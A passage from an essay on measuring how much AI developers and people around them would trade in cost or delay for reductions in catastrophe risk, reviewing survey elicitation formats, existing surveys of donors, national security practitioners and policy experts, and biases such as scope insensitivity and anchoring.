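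*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses a choice experiment to measure how much people value different ethical principles in AI systems. It argues that this format is more reliable than other ways of asking because it resembles real decisions. That is plausible for a manager who regularly compares competing proposals, but an engineer who has never chosen between reductions in catastrophe risk at different prices is likely to find even the twelfth set of packages about as unfamiliar as an open-ended question.

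### Dividing points

A researcher can also ask the engineer to divide 100 points between two improvements according to how much each matters to her: lowering the risk from 3.0% to 2.5%, and saving 2% of the research budget. The risk reduction is worth 3% of the budget to her, so she should split the points 60 to 40. That is 120 points per percentage point of risk and 20 points per percent of budget, so a percentage point of risk is again worth 6% of the budget.

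This calculation works only if she considers the amounts. If the saving were 10% of the budget instead of 2%, she should give it 77 points and the lower risk 23. But many people will answer as if asked whether safety or money matters more in general, and again give 60 points to the lower risk and 40 to the saving. Their implied price then rises from 6% to 30% of the budget per point of risk, even though their preferences haven't changed. A survey that asks people to weigh "safety" against "cost" without giving amounts can't produce a price.

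### Making an honest answer pay

These formats don't penalise careless or exaggerated answers. The *Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure*, which economists devised in 1964, penalises such answers by turning the open question into a purchase. The respondent states the most they would pay for an item, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the respondent buys the item at the drawn price; otherwise there is no sale.

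The bid determines whether the respondent buys but not the price they pay, so their best bid is their true value. Suppose someone values an item at $6. If they bid $8 and the price is $7, they pay $1 more than the item is worth to them. If they bid $4 and the price is $5, they miss the chance to buy it for $1 less than it is worth to them. A false bid changes the result only when the price falls between the bid and the true value. If every price between $0 and $10 is equally likely, an honest bid gains them $1.80 on average, and a bid of $4 or $8 gains $1.60. Bidding a third too high or too low therefore costs them only 20 cents on average, which gives people little reason to think hard about their bid.

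*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) notes that bidding honestly is the best policy here, whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. This is true when the item has a known value, but it can fail when the item is itself a gamble, as a lower chance of catastrophe is, and the bidder doesn't follow expected utility.

AI researchers have used the procedure for small purchases. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), each participant received a fixed sum, from which they paid for any chance they won by bidding to attempt a task with an AI tool and earn $0.50 if they succeeded. Someone who bids $0.25 and cares only about the average payoff must think they are at least 50% likely to succeed.

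In the largest of these applications, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four AI models without knowing which was which. After each of four rounds of conversation, participants bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each model. The researchers told them they would pick one model at random and provide it at cost to anyone who had bid at least that much. Using the cost instead of a random price works equally well as long as the bidder can't affect the cost. Participants also worked through two examples. In one, Alice bids $3 for a model that costs $4 and gets nothing. In the other, Bob bids $8 for a model that costs $3 and pays $3.

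The average bid was $2.96, and 18% of bids were zero. Participants bid $0.43 a week more for a model tuned to their own past ratings than for the standard model, and $0.33 more for one tuned to everybody's ratings. Each correct answer to the test questions about the amount due was associated with a bid about 50 cents lower, but adjusting for this left both premiums unchanged. If that pattern holds elsewhere, confusion about the rules distorts the size of bids more than the comparison between two products. The purchases weren't real, and Kirk and colleagues told participants at the debriefing that they couldn't provide the subscriptions.

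The obstacles are much greater for the testing programme. A company has a reason to bid honestly only if the researcher can carry out the sale, and no researcher can sell it a half-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. The company would have to commit to running the programme whenever the drawn cost fell below its bid. At 3% of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026, the programme would cost about $270 million, and a board is unlikely to let a random draw decide whether to spend that much. No one could verify afterwards that the risk had been 2.5% rather than 3.0%.

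Even if a company agreed, it would still be unclear whose money should be at stake. An engineer who bids with the company's budget loses almost nothing by bidding too high, whereas a bid from her own savings reveals what the reduction is worth to her household. Personal risks are much easier to handle. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label that would cut their own risk from an AI system with poor data security to zero in the next round of the experiment. The person who paid was the one made safer, and the experimenters controlled the risk. The nearest equivalent inside an AI company might be a team bidding part of its own computing allowance for an extra round of testing on its own model. That would measure how much the team wants more testing, but not what it thinks cutting catastrophe risk by half a percentage point is worth.

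### Small probabilities and the unit of cost

In every format except the purchase, respondents have to imagine two numbers, and the risk is the harder one. How a question presents the risk can change how large it seems. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, tried to explain why so few American drivers wore seat belts. Americans made about 163 billion trips by car and truck a year, so the chance of dying on any one trip was tiny, and each safe trip without a belt made belts seem unnecessary to the driver. The researchers suggested that thinking about a lifetime of driving might make the danger feel larger and lead more people to buckle up.

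The same arithmetic applies to AI. A risk of 3.0% a year adds up to 26% over ten years, and 2.5% a year to 22%. A researcher could therefore describe the benefit of an annual testing programme as "half a point a year" or "four points a decade", and the second will probably sound like more. Either is fair if the researcher gives the cost for the same period. The AI Futures Project's suggested limit of 1% a month comes to 11% a year, and a respondent might well accept the monthly figure and reject the annual one.

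For a single release, the risk is probably clearest as a count with a fixed denominator, such as 30 chances in 1,000 without the programme and 25 in 1,000 with it. If another question involves a reduction of 0.05 percentage points, the researcher should use a denominator of 10,000 in every question, because people who see "5 in 1,000" on one page and "5 in 10,000" on the next may notice only the 5.

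The choice of cost unit also needs care. Dollars are familiar, but $100 million is a bigger sacrifice for a start-up than for a large company. A share of budget is easier to compare between companies. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a similar measure for society, estimating that a typical person would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to cut an immediate 10% risk of extinction to zero. Engineers may find weeks of delay or a share of computing power easier to picture than dollars or a share of budget.

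A choice experiment can link these units. If it also varies the delay, and each week of delay lowers a package's value by 0.1 while each percent of budget lowers it by 0.2, then a week of delay is equivalent to 0.5% of budget. But this exchange rate is an average, and a week's value to a particular company depends on its lead over its rivals.

Some respondents will refuse to answer in money. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asked people what they would pay to get a better AI response instead of a worse one. It also tried a scale without money, on which one reference improvement counts as 1 and people value every other improvement relative to it. An AI company could use its existing testing as the reference. If it answered that the new programme is worth three times as much, that would help to rank safety measures, but the answer can be converted to a price only if somebody states what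 the reference is worth in money.

### Do the formats agree?

The engineer's price was about 6% in every format because the example assumed that she knew her own preferences. With real respondents, according to Zawojska, different formats very often produce different values for the same thing, and hundreds of studies have not settled why. Possible explanations include strategic answers, uncertainty, the influence of the first number people see, and the statistical methods researchers use to analyze the answers.

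The disagreement between formats largely disappears, though, when the experimenter tells each participant what a token is worth to them, for example by promising to buy it back for $6, and then asks for their willingness to pay. *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms* (Vossler and McKee, 2006) tested yes/no questions, payment cards and a multi-price format this way, and Zawojska counts it among several studies that find little difference between formats. So people seem able to report a value they already have. The disagreement arises when they must work one out on the spot, as most AI developers would have to for half a percentage point of catastrophe risk.

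Comparing formats fairly takes more respondents than an AI survey is likely to get. *Alternative non-market value-elicitation methods* uses seven samples for a single good. People in one sample made a real purchase, and people in the other six answered hypothetical questions, with a different format for each sample. The analysis fits one model of preferences to all seven samples so that differences in statistical method aren't mistaken for differences in preferences.

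Attempts to measure attitudes to risk have a worse record. In a review for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on hypothetical choices between gambles. People are much more cautious when selling a lottery ticket than when buying one, and they behave differently when choosing between two gambles than when pricing them. Even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the method, so a survey in one format might identify the wrong company as the most careful. Attitudes to risk are still somewhat consistent across areas of life. When people rate their own willingness to take risks in areas such as driving, health and money, a single underlying trait explains about 60% of the variation.

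Agreement is higher when people compare products they have just used. In PRISM-X, a participant's ratings and bids gave the same favourite model 72% of the time. But participants' behaviour during the conversations, such as which model they turned to first, matched their stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time.

For safety measures, the most important disagreement is between answers from *choosing* and *matching*. People choose when they pick one of two options, and they match when they fill in a missing number that would make the two equally good. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, showed that people reveal different trade-offs in the two tasks, which a person with stable preferences would not do. One problem described road safety in Israel, where about 600 people died in traffic accidents each year. One programme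 would cut deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and a cheaper one would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of participants took the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem without the $55 million and filled in the cost that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of them gave answers that implied a preference for saving more lives at $55 million.

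The more expensive programme saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $610,000 per life. Most people who chose between the programmes were willing to pay that, but almost no one who did the matching task was. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the most important attribute, here lives, gets more weight in choosing than in matching. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* later found the same gap between other tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or judged how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched or gave values in money, and ratings fell in between.

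Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that it depends on what people are trying to do, because telling two options apart draws attention to the most important attribute and making them equal does not. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people ranked gambles differently when rating them than when pricing them, but in a pattern that didn't fit Tversky and colleagues' explanation. Mellers and colleagues suggested that people switch to a different way of thinking when the task changes.

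If AI developers regard safety as more important than cost, yes/no questions and choice experiments should produce higher prices for risk reduction than open questions, even from the same people. It isn't obvious which price is right, because companies both choose and match. A board that approves or rejects a proposed testing programme is choosing, while a finance team that works out how much a given level of safety justifies spending is closer to matching. The same company might approve a measure at 8% of budget per point after setting a safety budget that implied 4%. A survey should therefore use the format that resembles the decision it is meant to predict.

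## What have AI developers and the people around them been asked so far?

As of October 7, 2026, no published survey appears to have asked AI companies' staff or executives what cost they would accept for a stated reduction in risk, let alone repeated the question at several costs. The closest evidence comes from people around the developers. Donors, the only one of these groups to name prices, have debated what they would pay for a tiny reduction in existential risk. US national security practitioners have said how much catastrophe risk society should accept, and AI policy experts have rated principles for limiting risk.

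### Donors and the price of 0.01 percentage points

In November 2021, a member of the effective altruism movement, whose followers try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, asked other members online how many dollars the movement should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Existential risk here meant the risk of any catastrophe that would permanently destroy more than half of the future's potential value. The member assumed that the money would come from a sympathetic funder with plenty of cash, such as the foundation Open Philanthropy.

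The person who asked also answered, at four different costs:

| Cost of removing 0.01 points | Cost per percentage point | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 billion | Fund it, if the estimate of the effect is robust |
| $300 million | $30 billion | Lean towards funding it if it is urgent, otherwise do more research first |
| $1 billion | $100 billion | Lean against funding it now, but pay for research and a small start |
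| Well over $10 billion | Well over $1 trillion | Don't fund it, and probably don't research it in depth |

For an urgent project, then, the most this person would pay for a 0.01-point reduction in risk is between $300 million and $1 billion. The answers describe a real trade-off, and the cost varies a hundredfold. But the risk reduction is the same in every row, so the list can't show whether the price per point would be the same for a larger or smaller reduction.

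Another participant tested this by asking whether the movement should also pay $100,000 for a thousandth of the reduction. The original asker said yes, with two reservations. Nobody knows how to estimate such a small effect reliably, and the time of the people who find and assess a project would be expensive compared with the grant. An asteroid project could still achieve the required reduction of 0.00001 percentage points if the chance of an asteroid catastrophe this century is one in a million and the project removes a tenth of it. The asker thought this would be a good deal at $100,000 if an outsider could run the project with little supervision and it was very unlikely to backfire.

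The reservation about staff time is the fixed-cost problem from the discussion of consistent answers. Suppose that assessing any project takes $50,000 of staff time, and a donor would pay at most $110 million for 0.01 points. This donor would accept the $100 million project but refuse the $100,000 one, because the smaller project's full cost would be $150,000 and the donor's limit for a thousandth of the reduction is $110,000. The asker's reply is therefore consistent with the earlier answers. But it is weak evidence of stable preferences, because the question included the fact that the cost-effectiveness was the same, and few people would contradict themselves after that hint.

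Other participants gave very different figures. One named $1 billion as a gut estimate. Another multiplied 7 billion people by 0.01% to get 700,000 expected lives, then multiplied that by $5,000, roughly what the best charities spend to save a life. The result was $3.5 billion, not counting future generations.

Another participant started at $100 million, then asked themselves whether they would take $100 million away from existing organisations to remove 0.01 points of risk. They wouldn't, and they halved their answer to $50 million, although the money and the risk reduction were the same in both versions. A developer might likewise approve a safety measure paid for with new money but reject it if a team had to give up an existing project.

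The highest figure attributed to an actual funder was $20 billion for a 0.01-point reduction in risk. The asker inferred it from an interview with a researcher at Open Philanthropy, by dividing $200 trillion for saving the whole world by 10,000. The result was 200 times the $100 million that the asker was comfortable with, and the asker found the gap confusing. Another participant explained that the interview was about research into faster responses to new pathogens, which the foundation saw as a conservative example of what its money could achieve. It expected work on AI risk to do more per dollar. The $20 billion was therefore a pessimistic estimate of what a reduction costs, not evidence that the foundation would pay that much while cheaper reductions were available.

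Governments have sometimes paid prices of roughly this size. The rough estimate for American asteroid defence mentioned earlier comes to $25 billion for each 0.01-point reduction in risk to the US population.

Much of the disagreement among the donors came from confusing what a reduction is worth with what a donor should pay for it. One participant used the value of all future years to calculate that a 0.01-point reduction was worth $70 billion if each year counts 5% less than the one before, and $100 trillion if it counts only 0.01% less (the two cases also assumed slightly different populations and values per person). The whole movement had perhaps $50 billion. A donor who spends everything on reducing risk should base the price on how much risk the same money would remove elsewhere, rather than on what the reduction is worth.

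A different participant answered on this basis, guessing how likely an existential catastrophe within 100 years would be if the movement lost various parts of its $50 billion. The last column divides the money lost by the increase in risk. The participant did this division only for the $2 billion loss.

| Money lost | Risk within 100 years | Increase in risk | Money per 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
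| Nothing | 10% | – | – |
| $2 billion | 10.13% | 0.13 points | $154 million |
| $5 billion | 10.35% | 0.35 points | $143 million |
| $10 billion | 10.8% | 0.8 points | $125 million |
| $20 billion | 12% | 2 points | $100 million |
| $50 billion | 17% | 7 points | $71 million |

In these guesses, risk rises faster than the amount of money lost, as it should in consistent answers. Losing 25 times as much money raises the risk about 54 times as much, because the movement would cut its least effective projects first. The participant should therefore demand a reduction of at least 7 points to give up $50 billion, but only 0.13 points to give up $2 billion. The respondent in the earlier example, who wanted only 0.4 points for a fifth of the budget, erred in the opposite direction. However, these guesses come from one person, who could compare them while writing them.

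None of these prices applies to an AI company. When a donor of this kind pays for one risk reduction, it gives up another, so the going rate for reductions sets its price. A company instead gives up chips, staff and products, so its price depends on how much it values them relative to safety. The donors' figures are also tentative. In 2022 the asker described the original answers as off the cuff, worried that people might base large decisions on them, and guessed that the true cost of reducing existential risk was more likely to be above them than below.

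### National security practitioners and acceptable risk

In a more formal survey, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked people who advise or work for the US government about AI catastrophe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 practitioners, 87% of whom serve or have served in government. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and collected answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026. The sample includes retired generals, diplomats, former senior officials, academics and private-sector experts. It probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue.

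The foreword compares the project to a decision the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942. He had to judge the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and decide whether to go ahead. The institute wanted to learn how policymakers weigh the benefits of advanced AI against the risk of losing control of it.

Two of its questions come close to that aim. One was how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, reports that 40% of respondents put this probability at 5% or higher. The other was how large a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate for the sake of the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. On that question, 35% of respondents chose a maximum below 1%, 26% chose 5% or higher (including 12% who would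 accept 20% or more), and 24% were too uncertain to pick a level. Respondents chose from ranges on both questions, and the report gives no medians for either.

Only 56 of the 111 gave a definite answer to both questions. Among them, 45% chose a higher range for the actual risk than for the acceptable risk, 16% chose the same range for both, and 39% chose a lower range for the actual risk. The report adds the first two groups and concludes that 61% judge the risk to be at or above their own limit. The institute's press release gives the 61% without mentioning that it describes only half the sample.

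Whether a majority think the risk is above the limit they would accept depends on the people who chose the same range twice. Someone who thinks the risk is 1.5% and would accept 4% is well within their limit, but would choose the 1% to 5% range both times. About 25 of the 56 people clearly think the risk is above their limit, and about nine could be on either side. So there may be a majority, but these answers don't establish that.

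The wording adds to the uncertainty, because the report paraphrases the question about acceptable risk in two ways. In the text, respondents give the highest risk that society should accept, but in the chart caption, they give the probability at which pursuing AI leadership would be *unacceptable*. A respondent who answers "5%" would allow a 5% risk on the first reading but not on the second.

On either reading, the answer is mainly a risk limit. The question comes closer to a trade-off by mentioning the benefits of AI leadership, but it doesn't specify their size. One respondent may picture slightly faster economic growth and another avoiding a military defeat by China. The survey also didn't vary the benefit, so it can't show whether people would accept more risk for a larger one.

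Respondents also didn't learn how far the risk would fall if the United States gave up its lead. Suppose a retired general puts the risk at 10% and would accept at most 5%. The general might still want to stay ahead if other countries would carry on regardless and the risk would fall only to 9%, but might gladly give up the lead if the risk would fall to 1%. The survey counts the general as above the limit in both cases, although the trade-offs are very different.

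Another question asked directly about the balance between the speed of AI development and safety. Thirty-eight percent of respondents wanted a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29% did the same for speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed toward caution, but the difference is about three people. The answers give only a priority, so we can't tell whether someone who leans towards safety would accept a week's delay or a year's.

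The survey asked respondents to divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with other technologies, such as biotechnology and robotics. The combination with software and cybersecurity received 22 points on average, about five more than an equal share. A similar question could have measured the trade-off between speed and risk by asking people to divide a budget between faster development and a testing programme with a known effect on risk.

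Respondents also rated how effective different measures would be at preventing a catastrophe. Roughly three-quarters gave model testing and evaluation one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. These ratings may help in choosing which measures to include in a trade-off question, but they don't show what respondents would give up to get those measures. An official could consider testing highly effective and still refuse to delay a military system by six months for it.

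People's estimates of the baseline risk vary widely. When respondents were asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. In the press release, the Institute for Security and Technology wrongly reports this median as a third of respondents expecting it to happen. If a survey question involved halving this risk but gave no baseline, a respondent who put the risk at 15% would be considering a reduction of 7.5 percentage points, while one who put it at 75% would be considering a reduction of 37.5.

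Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also suggest that deciding which actions to forbid, whatever the odds, may be more urgent than deciding how much risk to accept. Their respondents did agree much more about what to forbid. Ninety-six percent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas nearly a quarter wouldn't name an acceptable level of catastrophe risk. But prohibitions suit actions that a developer either takes or doesn't. They can't settle how many weeks to test a model or how much to spend on protecting it from theft, and in those cases the developer has to weigh cost against risk.

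### Policy experts and the cost of safety measures

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* explicitly covers cost. In September and October 2024, 166 experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One statement applied the nuclear industry's "grossly disproportionate" rule, described earlier, to AI companies. Average agreement with this statement was 0.90, a little below "somewhat agree".

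The statement gives a principle for making trade-offs but no amounts. Two experts could both strongly agree with it even if one considers a cost grossly disproportionate at twice the benefit and the other only at a hundred times the benefit. The survey included no figures for cost or risk, and it didn't repeat the statement for cheaper and more expensive measures.

It did, however, ask about actions that would burden a developer to different degrees. Several statements concerned *capability thresholds*, which specify the abilities that make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. The experts rated what these thresholds should help to decide:

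| Decision | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether to add safety measures | 1.21 |
| Whether to deploy the system | 0.79 |
| Whether to withdraw or shut down a deployed system | 0.71 |
| Whether to pause development | 0.50 |

Support falls as the likely cost to the developer rises, and the statement about pausing development divided the experts more than almost any other. The ratings can't show whether the experts were balancing cost against safety, because a pause and an extra safeguard differ in how much risk they remove as well as in cost, and respondents had to imagine both for themselves.

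The experts' support for a pause did rise with the seriousness of the danger. It averaged 0.83 if a model exceeded a capability threshold and the company couldn't make it safe enough, and 1.27 if the model crossed a *red line*, which the survey defines as an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. That change is in the right direction, but an average on a five-point scale can't show whether it is large enough.

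The experts had no clear favourite among the ways of setting a risk limit. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61, and an analysis of costs and benefits 0.59. They were neutral, at −0.02, about using the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving. They therefore didn't endorse using data on ordinary safety choices to decide how much AI risk is tolerable.

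They agreed much more strongly, at 1.23, that the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes limits hard to set and apply. The same difficulty affects any question about a half-point reduction in risk. The donor who would pay $100 million assumed a robust estimate. Respondents who likewise take the stated reduction as given are saying what they would pay for a benefit they could rely on. In practice, a developer would have to decide using a disputed estimate and might pay considerably less.

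### How close do these surveys come to developers?

The thresholds survey invited researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and many other institutions. It doesn't report the answers of AI company staff separately, but it compares the private sector with everyone else. Private-sector respondents were less keen on telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, with average agreement of 0.50 against 1.33 among the others. They also slightly opposed deciding which systems need closer scrutiny by how much computing power went into training them (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79).

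Notifying a public body is much less of a burden than pausing development, so resistance to it probably reflects attitudes to outside oversight more than an unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. The private-sector group also includes people from consultancies and other businesses that don't build the most capable models. All five of the group's averages in the comparison are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that only about a dozen people gave those answers.

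AI researchers have answered many other surveys, usually about when capabilities will arrive, how likely outcomes are, or which risks deserve the most attention. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 published researchers on the future of AI and another of 272 international experts on which risks to prioritise. Forecasts like these could supply the baseline for a trade-off question, and the priorities could help to choose which harm it asks about, but neither shows how much respondents would give up to lower a risk.

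The most direct statement from developers themselves is the employees' open letter on pacing AI development, mentioned earlier, rather than a survey. The signatories warned that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, so many people inside these companies evidently think the danger justifies some collective effort. But they asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible and did not specify how long it should last or how much risk it should remove, so an engineer who would accept a one-week delay and one who would accept two years could both have signed.

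## Why does the stated trade-off change with the price?

Economists have asked the public for decades what they would pay for safer cars, safer food and cleaner rivers. When the cost or the benefit changes, people's answers often change in ways that no stable set of preferences would produce. In the earlier example, the log developer's thresholds at 1%, 5% and 20% of budget were 0.10, 0.51 and 2.2 points, and the inconsistent second respondent's were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Surveys of the public suggest several reasons a sincere person could give answers like the second respondent's, and each affects the three thresholds differently.

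### Payments that hardly rise with the risk reduction

Economists have most often found weak *scope sensitivity*, which means that people offer only a little more money for a much larger risk reduction. When the payment is small, it should be almost proportional to the reduction. Someone who would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 should pay nearly $200 to lower it by 2 in 10,000, because spending another $100 would hardly change how much they value each remaining dollar.

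Corso, Hammitt and Graham tested this in a telephone survey of 1,104 Americans, with preliminary results in Hsu's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children’s Health Issues* (1999). Respondents considered buying a side-impact airbag that would lower their annual risk of dying in a car crash to 1.5 in 10,000. Interviewers told some of them that their current risk was 2.5 in 10,000 and the rest that it was 2.0 in 10,000, so the airbag removed twice as much risk for the first group. That group would pay only 1.48 times as much, a difference too large to be chance but clearly smaller than a doubling.

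The researchers had posted most respondents a picture to help them grasp such small risks. Some received a scale comparing the risk with other risks, such as dying in a fire, and some received a sheet of 25,000 dots. The table shows the median payments implied by the researchers' estimates.

| Picture of the risk | Payment to remove 0.5 in 10,000 | Payment to remove 1 in 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
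| None | $233 | $256 | 1.10 |
| Linear scale | $279 | $383 | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic scale | $207 | $342 | 1.65 |
| Dots | $159 | $306 | 1.92 |

Without a picture, people would pay almost the same for either airbag, so what they would pay to remove one chance in 10,000 fell from $466 to $256. With the dots, it fell only from $318 to $306. A sheet of dots is unlikely to change anyone's preferences about money and survival, so the people without one probably hadn't understood the size of the reduction. But each group had fewer than 300 people, and a difference this large between the dots and no picture would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

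Other surveys found even less sensitivity. Krupnick, Alberini and colleagues, also in Hsu, report that in an earlier airbag survey by Hammitt and Graham, people would pay only 23% more for twice the risk reduction. When the initial risks were higher, they would pay only 6% more for a reduction 50% larger. In a British survey from 1985, people would not pay significantly more to remove seven chances in 100,000 of dying on a bus trip than to remove one. According to Food Safety News' *Study* (2011), American shoppers would pay more for verifiably safer food, but the amount also didn't rise in proportion to how serious the illness could be.

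Suppose an engineer would spend 3% of the budget to remove half a percentage point of catastrophe risk. The table shows how the price implied by her answers would change under two of the airbag results, first the overall ratio of 1.48 for each doubling of the risk reduction, then the ratio of 1.10 from the group that saw no picture.

| Risk reduction | Cost accepted (ratio 1.48) | Implied price per point | Cost accepted (ratio 1.10) | Implied price per point |
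|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 2.0% | 8.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% |
| 0.5 points | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 1.0 points | 4.4% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 2.0 points | 6.6% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 1.8% |

A log developer's price would fall only from 6.0% to 5.7% over the same range. When the payment is nearly fixed, the researcher more or less chooses the price by choosing how large a reduction to offer. Krupnick and colleagues similarly point out that in surveys that put a value on a human life, a researcher can help guarantee a reasonable-looking value by adjusting the size of the risk reduction.

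All these surveys asked for a payment. When a survey asks for a trade-off threshold instead, respondents may not adjust the risk reduction enough. Someone who raises it by 48% each time the cost doubles would state thresholds of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.54 points at costs of 1%, 5% and 20% of budget. An increase of 10% per doubling would give 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15. The second respondent's answers of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 lie between these two patterns.

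The error also reverses direction when respondents state thresholds instead of payments. In the table, the price falls as the stakes grow. When threshold answers rise by 48% per doubling of cost, the price rises from 10% of budget per point at the lowest cost to 37% at the highest. The same engineer could therefore seem to care less about safety as the stakes grow in one questionnaire and more in another, although she simply adjusted her answers too little in both. It is an extrapolation that people under-adjust thresholds as much as payments, but a researcher who sees the price rise with cost shouldn't assume that respondents really care more about large risks.

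Fixed costs of adoption, discussed earlier, can produce a similar first step, but if they are the cause, the threshold should rise at least as fast per extra percent of budget between 5% and 20% as between 1% and 5%. With weak sensitivity, where the threshold rises 48% each time the cost doubles, the increase per extra percent falls from 0.037 points in the lower range to 0.020 in the upper one.

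Disbelief is harder to rule out. A person who doubts the interviewer's figures and assumes that one airbag does about as much good as another would probably pay about the same for both. The dots are some evidence against this explanation, since they gave nobody a reason to trust the figures more. Doubt would be much more reasonable for AI, because nobody can show that a testing programme removes two points of risk rather than one.

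How often such tests fail depends heavily on how willingness to pay is calculated. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 120 data sets from surveys that asked a single yes/no question about a price. The data allowed 52 comparisons between groups where theory predicts which group should pay more, for example because it was offered a larger health benefit. Between 26% and 73% of the comparisons showed a significant difference in the predicted direction, depending on the calculation method.

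With one widely used method, only two of the 17 comparisons about personal health risk passed. However, 12 of those 17 come from a single article, and of the 33 comparisons of all kinds that failed, 15 passed a less demanding version of the test. Whitehead and colleagues warn against treating the results as a verdict on the validity of such surveys. Even a pass shows only that people paid more for the larger benefit, so the airbag survey as a whole would pass although its answers fall well short of proportionality.

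### An arbitrary first answer

People can also give answers that look orderly but start from an almost random number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. A number that influences an answer in this way is called an *anchor*.

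The students were much surer of how the products compared. More than 95% of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, whatever their social security number. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness". In their account, people have a range of acceptable prices in mind, an irrelevant number can determine where in that range their first answer falls, and their later answers stay consistent with the first.

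Their later experiments used annoying noises, because nobody has a market price in mind for those. After hearing a sample, participants stated the smallest payment they would accept to listen again, under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rules described earlier. In one experiment, 90 students priced noises lasting 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Half started with the shortest and half with the longest.

| Order | First price | Second price | Third price |
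|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 for 100 seconds | $5.56 for 300 seconds | $7.15 for 600 seconds |
| Longest first | $5.16 for 600 seconds | $3.65 for 300 seconds | $2.01 for 100 seconds |

Both groups sensibly wanted more money for longer noises, but their first prices differed by only 37%, although one group's first noise lasted six times as long as the other's. Participants seem to have had little idea what to charge at first, and then adjusted up or down from their first price. As a result, the group that ended with the 100-second noise charged about half as much for it as the group that started with it.

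A survey about safety costs could go wrong in the same way. Suppose two engineers each start with a threshold of 0.10 points because it sounds reasonable, then scale it to the other costs exactly as a log developer would. The engineer who sees the 1% cost first gives 0.10 points for 1%, 0.51 for 5% and 2.2 for 20%. The engineer who sees the 20% cost first gives 0.10 points for 20%, 0.023 for 5% and 0.0045 for 1%. Both are consistent across costs, but the second would accept a risk reduction 22 times smaller for the same cost. So a respondent can pass the consistency test without having had any preference about the level of the threshold before the survey began.

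Perfect scaling is also a generous assumption. In the noise experiment, a sixfold increase in duration raised the price by a factor of only 1.9 in one order and 2.6 in the other. If engineers adjusted as little, their stated thresholds would be too close together as well as too high or too low.

Anchors can affect people's answers even when they carry no useful information. If a survey mentions a cost of 20% of budget, a rational person might infer that somebody competent thinks a safety programme is worth that much. But the students knew that their social security numbers were irrelevant, so this can't explain why those numbers affected their answers. Ariely and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in another experiment, in which participants priced three different noises. Before pricing each noise, they considered a payment. Some considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the others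 considered the same payments in reverse order. By the third noise, everybody had seen all three numbers, so anyone using them as information should have reached the same view. However, those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45.

Practice and competition didn't help much either. Participants who priced noises nine times in a row were as far apart at the end as at the beginning. When people bid against each other in groups of six to eight, bids grew closer within each group, but not between groups with different anchors. People at an AI company who had all heard the same number might likewise agree firmly on an arbitrary price.

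Starting points are also a known problem in surveys that follow one yes/no question with another. Whitehead and colleagues note that the second question makes the estimate more precise but risks pulling answers towards the first price. Even a single yes/no question may pull answers towards the price it mentions. Bateman found that people seem much more certain when they say yes or no to a price than when they have to name one, and could not rule out that the price itself affects the answer.

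### The range of costs on offer

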